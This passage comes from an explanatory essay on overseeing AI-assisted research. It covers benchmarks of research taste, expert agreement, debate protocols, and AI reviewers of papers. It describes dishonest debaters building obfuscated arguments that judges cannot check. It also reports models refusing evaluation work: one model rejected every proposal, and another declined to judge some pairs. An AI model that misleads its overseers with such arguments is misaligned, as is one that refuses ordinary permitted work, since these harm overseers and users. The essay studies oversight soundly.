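When experts disagree because their values differ, there may be no fact about which of them is right. In one recorded discussion, two researchers considered a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a rival proposal, and they agreed to disagree. A non-expert's view of which researcher is right can't be more or less accurate until someone decides how much novelty matters.

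A laboratory can make that decision for its own purposes. The researchers' instructions already settled a few such matters, for instance that a proposal should not lose marks for using the wrong dataset, since that is easy to fix. Values and forecasts are also hard to separate, because people who rate a project's importance differently may differ only in what they expect of future AI systems.

### From 53% to 77%

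The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, working in two pairs. After discussion, they revised their scores and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two in the other pair, so partners could not raise the measured agreement just by persuading each other.

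Discussion did not increase the researchers' overall agreement, which was 53% before and 49% after. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and these made up fewer than one in five of the comparisons after discussion. The headline rise from 53% to 68% therefore combines the effects of discussion and of dropping less confident judgments. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so pooling opinions does not explain the improvement. Perhaps discussion corrected misreadings, or showed people which of their opinions they could defend. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so chance could easily have moved it by 12 points either way.

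Baig and colleagues then built TASTE, a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing AI models), from the clearest judgments. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart on the five-point scale. That researcher's preference became the label, the answer that counts as correct. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs, covering 50 of the original 135 proposals.

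It was hard to estimate how often other researchers would agree with these labels, because in 74 of the 92 pairs of proposals, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Suppose the safeguards proposal was labelled better than one written for another question. Baig and colleagues took a score for the safeguards proposal from one of the two researchers in the opposing pair, and a score for the other proposal from one of the two in the opposing pair for that question. They counted it as agreement if the safeguards proposal scored higher. They left out ties, which removed seven pairs, and estimated 77% agreement on the other 85.

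Combining scores from different people adds noise. A strict researcher might give the safeguards proposal a 2 while a generous one gives its rival a 3, even though both would have chosen the safeguards proposal if they had seen the two side by side. Baig and colleagues think the 77% is slightly too low for this reason. The more common measure counts only pairs for which another researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83%, but they could apply it to only 50 of the 92 pairs, and those 50 may have been easier to agree on.

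The 77% also depends on a few proposals and a few people. Four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, and the estimated agreement on the other 52 is about 70%. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the labels.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of 19 AI models on TASTE, matching 60% of the labels. The margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues point out that these included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

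Some of the models' low scores come from giving a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which judges were told to ignore because all the proposals answered it well enough. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions and 31% when they answered the same one. On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, hiding the question raised the average score of five models by 17 points. A model that scores poorly on TASTE could also still be good at other parts of research, such as the experimental design that Jaffe and Sherburn tested.

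### The agreement ceiling

If experts are sometimes wrong, even a perfect judge will not match all of their labels. The agreement ceiling is the highest score a judge can expect against those labels. Under simple assumptions, one can estimate it from how often experts agree with each other.

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two experts each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

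agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that experts do better than chance, gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

At 68% agreement, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6, so p = 0.80. At 53% agreement, p is about 0.62. Now take a judge who is right with probability q, also independently. The judge matches an expert's label when both are right or both are wrong:

score = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

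A perfect judge has q = 1 and therefore scores p. Against labels that are right 80% of the time, the ceiling is 80%. A judge who scores 60% against the same labels satisfies 0.6 = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), so q is about 0.67. The same score of 60% can mean very different things:

| Agreement between two experts | Each expert's accuracy, and the ceiling | True accuracy of a judge who scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
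| 53% | 62% | 91% |
| 58% | 70% | 75% |
| 68% | 80% | 67% |
| 77% | 87% | 64% |
| 83% | 91% | 62% |

The 77% that Baig and colleagues report for human researchers is thus roughly what another researcher would score on TASTE, not the highest possible score. A judge who scored 85% would be more accurate than the researchers. The 87% in the table assumes that the labelers and the checkers were equally accurate. But only the labelers had to be strongly confident, so the labels may be more than 87% accurate. They could even be perfect, in which case the checkers were right 77% of the time and Fable 5's true accuracy is 60%.

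Imperfect labels do little damage to the main measure used in sandwiching, the share of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts that assistance closes. Suppose that unaided non-experts are right 55% of the time, assisted ones 70% and experts 80%, so that assistance closes 60% of the gap. Against labels that are right 80% of the time, the three groups would score 53%, 62% and 68%. The gap closed would still be 60%, because the label errors shrink every difference in the same proportion. An experimenter would need nearly three times as many comparisons to measure the smaller differences equally well, but wouldn't need to know which labels are wrong.

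This stops working when agreement falls to 50%, because every judge, even a perfect one, then scores 50%. In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. Baig and colleagues concluded that the result was mostly noise, which makes it weak evidence that the two kinds were equally good.

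Agreement is also low on work other than safety proposals. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare research reports that an AI system had produced by refining ideas and running small experiments. Five people judged each of ten pairs, and two people judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. An AI judge agreed with individual people 68% of the time. The formulas put each person's accuracy at 70% and the AI judge's at 95%, but the margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. The lower end implies an accuracy of 60% for the AI judge, and the upper end is impossible under the formulas' assumptions, because even a perfect judge would agree with individual people only 70% of the time. Ten pairs are too few to rank the AI judge against the people. The AI judge may also have shared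 some of their leanings, in which case the formulas do not apply.

### Mistakes that experts share

The agreement equation has a second solution, in which experts are right only 20% of the time. They still agree 68% of the time because they often make the same mistakes. Researchers are unlikely to be that inaccurate when judging proposals in general, but they could be for some kinds of proposal.

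Suppose that on three pairs out of four, each expert is right 80% of the time. On the fourth, the worse proposal has an appealing feature that misleads experts, and each is right only 20% of the time. Two experts still agree on 68% of pairs overall, but each expert's accuracy is 65% instead of 80%. Scored against one expert's choices, a perfect judge would get 65%, slightly below the 68% another expert would get. Someone who always picked the proposal that experts tend to favour would score 80% while being right only 75% of the time. An assisted non-expert who learned to see past the appealing feature would therefore seem to get worse.

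The estimate can be too high even if nothing misleads the experts. If 36% of pairs are so easy that every expert gets them right, and each expert guesses at random on the rest, agreement is again 68%, and accuracy is also 68%. Equally able experts who agree on 68% of pairs can be at most 80% accurate.

Experts may share mistakes of this kind. For example, the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues were too impressed by AI-written ideas. In TASTE, the researchers tended to prefer whichever proposal AI models rated as newer and less practical, while the models' ratings of importance were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. Preferring newer, less practical proposals may be good judgment, and the instructions did tell researchers not to worry much about whether a project would fit its time limit. But a shared bias toward novelty would also raise agreement, just as shared good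 judgment would. Such a bias is more likely because all ten researchers came through two AI safety organisations and worked from the same instructions.

An assistant could add to the problem if it has learned from the same researchers' papers and blog posts, because it may pass their preferences on to the non-experts it helps. The non-experts would then agree with the experts more often, but an experimenter who had only expert labels could not tell whether they had also become more accurate.

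### What filtering keeps and what it removes

The argument for filtering is that a test without it would barely detect improvements in judges' accuracy. If assistance made judges 15 points more accurate, their score would rise by less than four points against labels with 53% agreement, but by 11 points against labels with 77% agreement. Detecting the 11-point rise would take about a ninth as many comparisons. A laboratory would struggle to afford the larger test when it has to pay researchers to read, score and argue to produce the labels.

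The filtering is also less circular than it may sound, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs by one researcher's confidence and scores, without looking at whether others agreed. They also kept the 16 pairs on which most of the opposing scores contradicted the label. But they used agreement in the same data to show that their filters worked, so new data might give a lower figure than 77%. Agreement was much lower when they collected judgments on another 24 questions, from only four of the researchers and with a slightly different way of generating proposals.

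The objection to filtering is that it removes the cases that make research hard to evaluate. Some of these disagreements are noise, such as judgments by people who had misread the text. But differences over forecasts and values caused 44% of the recorded disagreements, and research leaders spend much of their time arguing about such differences. A benchmark that leaves out most of these cases is more like an exam than like the work it is supposed to represent, much as QuALITY became when its makers dropped ambiguous questions.

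The two-point minimum gap in scores matters at least as much. In the full dataset, 72% of the scores were a 2 or a 3, and the minimum gap excludes every comparison between two proposals in that range, as well as every comparison between a 4 and a 5. Success on TASTE would therefore show that a judge can tell weak proposals from strong ones, which is useful to a laboratory that wants to discard the worst of its 80 drafts, but it would provide little evidence about whether the judge can pick the best three.

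For that coarser task, the third premise is at least plausible. Confident researchers agree often enough to provide a standard, as long as they don't share too many mistakes, and the gap closed can still be measured. But Baig and colleagues tested no non-experts, with or without an assistant, so nobody yet knows how large the gap on TASTE is. For close decisions between good proposals, the premise mostly fails, because the label depends heavily on which expert supplied it. An assisted judge could be more useful there by finding out what the experts disagree about. If two researchers disagree about the safeguards proposal because one expects the transcripts to help attackers and the other doesn't, the laboratory would learn more from a small pilot experiment than from a third opinion.

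## Long chains of reasoning

The fourth premise is that what works for short answers also works for long reasoning. The proposals that the researchers in *TASTE* disagreed about were only 200 to 250 words long, and a finished paper has many more places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

The QuALITY question about the alien ship needs very little reasoning, because one quotation from the story is almost enough to answer it. A laboratory that ran the safeguards experiment might conclude that extra information does not help attackers. That conclusion would depend on the coding task, the model that plays the attacker, the number of transcripts, each attacker's computing budget and the definition of a successful attack. It would also depend on how many runs the researchers did, which ones they threw out, and whether the experiment was large enough to detect a difference.

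Some research mistakes leave no trace in the finished paper. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from social science, where an AI agent should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then analyse the most surprising one. A reader who sees only that statistic cannot know that the agent calculated the others.

### How false alarms add up

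Suppose a judge checks an argument step by step, catches a flawed step 90% of the time and wrongly flags a sound one 5% of the time. Suppose also that the judge's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of flagging at least one step of a sound argument with n steps is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If one of the n steps is flawed, the argument passes only if the judge misses the flaw and accepts all the other steps, so the chance of a flag is

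1 − 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

The last three rows of the table assume that half of all arguments contain one flaw.

| | 3 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flag on a sound argument | 14% | 79% |
| Chance of a flag on an argument with one flaw | 91% | 98% |
| Chance that an argument with a flag is flawed | 86% | 55% |
| Share of all arguments that pass | 47% | 12% |
| Chance that an argument that passes is flawed | 10% | 10% |

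The judge is equally good at each step in both columns, but a flag on a long argument is barely more informative than a coin toss. Approval is as informative as before, but the judge seldom gives it, and a laboratory that accepted only papers without a flag would reject nearly four out of five sound ones. To bring the false alarm rate for 30-step arguments back down to 14%, the judge would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of sound steps.

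Most flags on a long argument also point to the wrong place. A flawed argument with 30 steps gets an average of 0.9 correct flags and 1.45 false ones, while one with three steps gets 0.9 correct flags and 0.1 false ones.

A second judge would help a lot if their errors were independent of the first judge's. If the second judge had the same error rates and rechecked each flagged step, and only steps flagged by both counted, the two would flag 7% of sound 30-step arguments, and a flag would mean a flaw 92% of the time. But two people who misunderstand the same statistical test will wrongly flag the same step. Errors with a common cause can also make the first check more accurate than the table suggests, because a judge with one misunderstanding may wrongly flag five steps in one paper and none in the next.

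Longer arguments usually contain more flaws. If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, 6% of three-step arguments and 45% of 30-step arguments have at least one flaw.

### Noticing a flaw and finding it

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides some real error rates. The paper collects long solutions and arguments in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on what was wrong. For law, surgery and Lojban, reviewers checked AI-written arguments sentence by sentence. The table shows how well specialists matched the verdicts on which reviewers had agreed. The last column applies the formula above to these rates.

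| | Flawed sentences caught | Sound sentences wrongly flagged | Chance of a flag on 30 sound sentences, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (one expert) | 82% | 4% | 67% |
| Surgery (vote of three clinicians) | 90% | 9% | 93% |
| Lojban (one expert) | 87% | 1% | 30% |

The Lojban rate is very uncertain because it comes from one wrong flag on 83 sentences. A false flag on an unimportant sentence also does little harm. Even so, assisted non-experts would need to raise fewer false alarms than the lawyers and clinicians, who were specialists, before a flag on a long paper was much evidence of an error.

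Another part of *FindTheFlaws* tested AI models on 191 GPQA questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one in numbered steps. Experts had rewritten most of the flawed solutions to fool non-experts, even those who could search the web. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 96% of the flawed solutions, but it also rejected 45% of the correct ones. With equal numbers of each, only 68% of its rejections were right. It identified the first error in 62% of the flawed solutions, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 65%. GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 41%.

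Some of these misses may occur because it is unclear where an error begins. Even a model that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side, with labels, matched the experts' location only 74% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But the difference between noticing an error and locating it matters for any assistant, because a judge can check an objection to a particular step much more easily than a warning that something is wrong somewhere.

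Flaws were hardest to find when the conclusion was right. Recchia and colleagues tested this with explanations that were right about whether a program worked but gave bad reasons. The best model identified the faulty reasoning 24% of the time, and expert programmers agreed with each other's descriptions of it only 26% of the time. The low agreement suggests the task is partly ambiguous. A research paper can also reach a true conclusion through a bad argument, and a reviewer who already believes the conclusion may have little reason to keep looking for flaws.

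*FindTheFlaws* does not separate its results by length, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as arguments get longer. The 2022 sandwiching trial and the debate experiments with human judges don't show this either, because they compared kinds of help, not short and long reasoning on the same subject. But some early debates between people had problems with long arguments.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

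Debate was supposed to spare the judge from checking every step. In the recursive version, debaters split a claim into smaller claims, pick one they disagree about and split it again, until they reach a question the judge can answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a dispute over a large piece of software that comes down to which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

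This works only if the honest debater knows which smaller claim is false. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest illustration is a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some value X, and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors, and finding the factors of such a number is far harder than showing that it has some. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can split the range again,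 and nearly every small claim the judge checks will be true.

In this case a judge might notice that the argument takes a suspiciously difficult route. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has a set of false claims to build on. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied.

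Judges can't reject every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because honest arguments are often long too. Two honest physics arguments had each reached about 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. A dishonest critic could say that one of those claims was probably wrong without saying which. To side with the honest debater on a small claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

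They also point out that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check. An expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn, or on a feeling for which approaches usually work. Similarly, an AI assistant might recognise a bad experimental design because it has learned from thousands of others, but be unable to give a non-expert a short reason.

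These debates show that obfuscation can happen, but not how common it is. Elizabeth Barnes has since suggested that her honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Geoffrey Irving thinks later experiments were too small in various ways to detect the problem. Both were commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain-language account of a protocol designed to deal with obfuscation.

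### Making the prover find the error

In prover-estimator debate, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A debate between a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, goes as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob says how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks one that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until a human can judge it directly.

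Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors and loses points when she predicts it incorrectly. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so she gains little from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's average score low when she is dishonest, using computing power comparable to hers.

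Bob's doubts can also defeat an honest Alice, so her argument has to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts must not change the probability of the conclusion much. If an argument has 30 independent steps that must all be right, the conclusion has a 74% chance of being right when each step has a 99% chance, but only a 40% chance when each step has a 97% chance. If a finding instead stands as long as two out of three independent experiments are sound, the same change from 99% to 97% lowers its chance by less than half a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to a common check in meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Researchers leave out one study at a time and see whether the conclusion changes.

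Without stability, the protocol still gives Alice no reason to lie, but it may reject a correct argument, which is a serious drawback for research. Barnes, who admired the theory, said that it does not solve her original examples and that it excludes any argument in which every step must hold. The safeguards experiment relies largely on an argument of this kind, because an unequal computing budget could invalidate the result even if everything else were right.

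Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then show that her argument is too sensitive to a few errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

Their example is a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says two thirds of the papers meet this condition. If the assumption is not justified, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be wrong or fail to support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of these at random. If she says 50 out of 99 papers meet the condition, a single bad one could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Bob can object that this argument is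 too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

The chance of catching a false claim shrinks with every level of splitting. Suppose each claim splits into 99 parts, three times over, which gives 970,299 claims at the bottom. If every level resembles the two-thirds majority, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance (¼ × ¼ × ¼) of catching a false claim, and about 190 runs are enough for a 95% chance. If all 99 parts must be true at every level, the chance for one run can be as low as 1 in 970,299.

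This guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier one holds on average over many questions, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only through questions and answers. The fourth premise therefore has some theoretical support for research that can survive a few errors, but much less for a long chain in which every step is necessary.

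Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested such a protocol in practice by training small language models to play prover and estimator on QuALITY questions. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's smaller claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training, and do not think the result refutes the theory. They also argue that small scale alone does not explain the failure, but their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and they did not measure obfuscation.

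### What the human still has to get right

The theorems treat human judgment as an oracle, meaning that the protocol takes the human's answer to every small question as correct. Suppose the person judging the last claim in each of the 190 runs wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones. An honest Alice would lose about 9 or 10 runs through human error. A dishonest Alice whose false claim has a 1 in 64 chance of exposure in each run would lose about 12, so even these ordinary error rates would make the two hard to distinguish.

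Voting can reduce random errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it to make arguments stable by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over many pieces of evidence. But the pieces of evidence must be independent, and the protocol cannot check whether they are. If they aren't, the vote can give the wrong answer, and the guarantee against dishonest arguments no longer applies to the original question.

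Shared human errors are harder to remove. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving accepts that a systematic bias could make the underlying argument unsafe before debate begins. His example is safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new scheme might work. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

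Some small questions in research can be answered reliably, such as whether the attackers had equal budgets. Others are hard even though they are small, such as how much evidence an experiment on a model built to misbehave provides about whether the next AI system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). Splitting up the problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far they are in alignment research.

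### Ten papers and one assumption

A laboratory also has to combine findings, and it can get this wrong even when it has judged every paper correctly. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each provide evidence that the next AI system is not scheming, and all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a laboratory initially thinks its next system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a dangerous system would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The odds are then only about 10 to 1,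 leaving a 9% chance that the system is dangerous. A hundred more papers with the same assumption would hardly change these odds.

A reviewer could approve each paper for good reasons, with its assumption clearly stated, and still badly underestimate the risk if the papers' errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of correlation: AI researchers that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and papers that share methods. A new ability can also make many papers wrong at once. For example, if the next system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out will be wrong.

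Choosing a few key papers makes the correlations easier to follow, but if an AI agent chooses them, the laboratory has to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues point to safety-engineering methods that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They do not think existing oversight protocols combine correlated evidence satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob adjust his probability for one claim according to whether earlier ones are true, if he knows how the claims are related. Picking papers at random, as in the newer protocol, could quickly expose a false assumption that every paper shares, but only if the person judging them recognised it as false.

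The usual check from meta-analysis, leaving out one paper at a time, would also miss the problem. Dropping any one of the ten papers would barely change the conclusion, so the evidence would look stable. An assistant could help more by listing what each paper assumes and working out what evidence would remain if each assumption were false. In this case, none would remain if their shared assumption were false, but somebody would still have to estimate how likely that assumption was to be true.

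## Evidence from research and other open-ended work

The fifth premise is that the assistant supplies the knowledge about research quality that the judge lacks. For example, to help someone who is reading ten papers that share a hidden assumption, an assistant has to identify the assumption and explain why it matters.

Most of the evidence comes from studies in which an AI model evaluates research alone. These can show what the model knows, but testing whether that knowledge would help a person requires an experiment with assisted people. There are a few good experiments with assisted researchers and very little on assisted non-experts. Results for experts may not hold for non-experts, who are less able to recognise a bad suggestion.

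### Spotting a planted flaw

*Tampered ML* tests the assistant alone. Ebadian and colleagues took experiments from highly rated papers at three machine-learning conferences and had AI models write each one up as a proposal. The models then copied each proposal and added one methodological flaw to the copy. This produced 1,858 pairs, and the flaw typically changes about 2% of the text. The researchers removed pairs that were easy for some of the models.

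Each model judged every pair of proposals twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit for a pair only if it picked the sounder proposal both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% and Fable 5 about 79%, though Fable 5 declined to judge 7.8% of the pairs and the researchers used Opus 5's answers for those. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%.

If each order counts separately, the two best models were right 86% to 88% of the time. These figures imply that reversing the order changed their choice on roughly one pair in six. When they chose the same proposal both times, they were right well over 90% of the time. Someone using such an assistant could therefore find out which answers to distrust by asking again with the order reversed, which takes no expertise.

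The models often identified the flaw and still chose the flawed proposal. Some treated detail as a sign of rigour. One, for example, excused a leak of information into the experiment because the proposal disclosed it, whereas the sound version didn't specify the procedure. Others defended a flawed step as common practice or repeated the proposal's own justification for it. One model called a proposal's exclusion of certain failures from its results a red flag, but when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order, it called the same exclusion a perfect solution to the problem.

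Suppose the safeguards proposal gave the best-informed attacker twice the computing budget, on the grounds that this attacker needs more time to read its extra material. A model's response might mention the unequal budgets and then praise the proposal for being open about them.

A person might do better at this point. Once the assistant has mentioned the budgets, even a non-expert may see that they spoil the comparison. The way people question the assistant could also matter. When Ebadian and colleagues gave two models hints, the models did better when told that one proposal contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. A judge who works through a list of common flaws may therefore learn more than one who just asks which proposal is better. Ebadian and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the task, with or without an assistant, so this remains a guess.

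They did use people to check the answer key. Validators with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and the researchers gave priority to pairs that the strongest models had got wrong. The validators first compared the two proposals without knowing which one had been tampered with. They then saw the intended flaw and decided whether it was real and made the experiment worse. They accepted 166 pairs. After correcting for the focus on difficult pairs, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the whole collection is valid, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. When validators rejected a pair, they usually saw the change as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off.

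Validators accepted only 66% of the pairs that three leading models all got wrong, compared with 93% of those that at least two of the models got right. Some of the models' apparent mistakes are therefore probably errors in the answer key, and the best models may be somewhat better at this task than their scores suggest.

Even so, Ebadian and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as optimistic estimates for real oversight. A real proposal can have several weaknesses that affect one another, and reviewers don't have a nearly identical sound version to show them where to look. To measure the effect of removing the second version, the researchers had models score each proposal by itself from 0 to 100. Opus 5 was again the best, but it gave the sound proposal the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring proposals individually is closer to what a laboratory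 needs, since it usually has many unrelated proposals to sort through.

### Deciding whether a proposal is worth running

Models working alone also tend to approve the proposals they judge. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models this way on 1,099 proposals. They extracted the proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, left out the results, and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals from low-scoring papers.

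Telling the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong cut that figure to 19.9%, but the models also recognised only 36.2% of the proposals from high-scoring papers, down from 91.8%. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. An assistant this sensitive to instructions is a problem for non-experts because they cannot independently tell which wording produces the better verdict.

The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had seen each paper's results and the models had not. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same material the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound. All 12 models are older than the best models on *Tampered ML*, so current assistants may be less lenient.

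An experiment can be sound and still not be worth running. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, had six models read seven new papers on language processing and propose a total of 415 small follow-up experiments. The models ranked their proposals before seeing any results, and other AI agents then attempted all the experiments, including the lowest-ranked. Three AI auditors judged the outcomes, and AI judges searched for earlier work. Together, they considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new.

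The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than the experiment each model had written down first. No people judged the experiments, so the study shows how well models agree with other models about what is valuable, and experienced researchers may disagree with them.

The strongest result for a model working alone is still Opus 5.5's efficiency at designing experiments in *TasteVal*. Jaffe and Sherburn report that it also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts. But in that test the model saw the result of each experiment before designing the next, so it could recover from a bad idea within hours. A model that rates a proposal has no experimental results to help it correct a mistake.

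Fable 5 did well on *Tampered ML* but was only narrowly above chance at matching researchers' overall preferences in *TASTE*. The tests differ in many ways, but together they suggest that current models are better at judging whether a comparison is fair than which of several fair comparisons is most worth funding. Because an assistant cannot convey information it lacks, the fifth premise is more plausible for errors of method than for a project's importance.

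### What AI reviewers say about finished papers

A score is weak evidence of whether an assistant's explanation would help anyone. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied the explanations in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected the published peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals and had three AI models review the same versions of the papers that the human reviewers had seen. The models worked alone, with access to the text, figures, supplementary files and any code. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms in the physical, biological and health sciences.

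The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if they rated it above 0, they also judged whether it came with enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper.

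| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, while the other two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best human.

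The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the models could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and typically raised seven. Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider this limit a handicap for the models, but it may also have helped the models, since a human who lists every small correction lowers the average significance of the review. Second, the models' advantage depends on judgments of significance, on which scientists often disagreed. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they chose the same level 60% of the time.

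The AI reviews did contain things that experts had missed. About 26% of the models' criticisms appeared in no human review of the paper, and 82% of these were correct. An assistant like this could help a judge a great deal, provided the judge can recognise the incorrect criticisms.

About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear, so if its errors are independent, a review with five criticisms has about an even chance of containing at least one bad one. Most of the models' incorrect criticisms had three causes: ignorance of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers and their supplementary files, and treating minor issues as serious. A non-expert can correct the second kind of error by finding the passage the model overlooked, but doesn't know the subfield well enough to reject a criticism that misunderstands how it works.

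A second opinion from another model is less useful than one from another person. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviews of the same paper and found that 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made essentially the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two humans. Several assistants may raise the same objection because they have similar tendencies, and a non-expert could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

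### Researchers with an assistant

The most informative experiment on assisted researchers found that AI help made them worse at finding serious mistakes. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team received a published social-science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up).

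Thirty-three teams worked without AI, and 35 could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. In the other 35, ChatGPT led the work. Members of these teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article or look at its data and code. The main models available were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and everyone who used them had an hour's training first.

| Average per team, or share of teams | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
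|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
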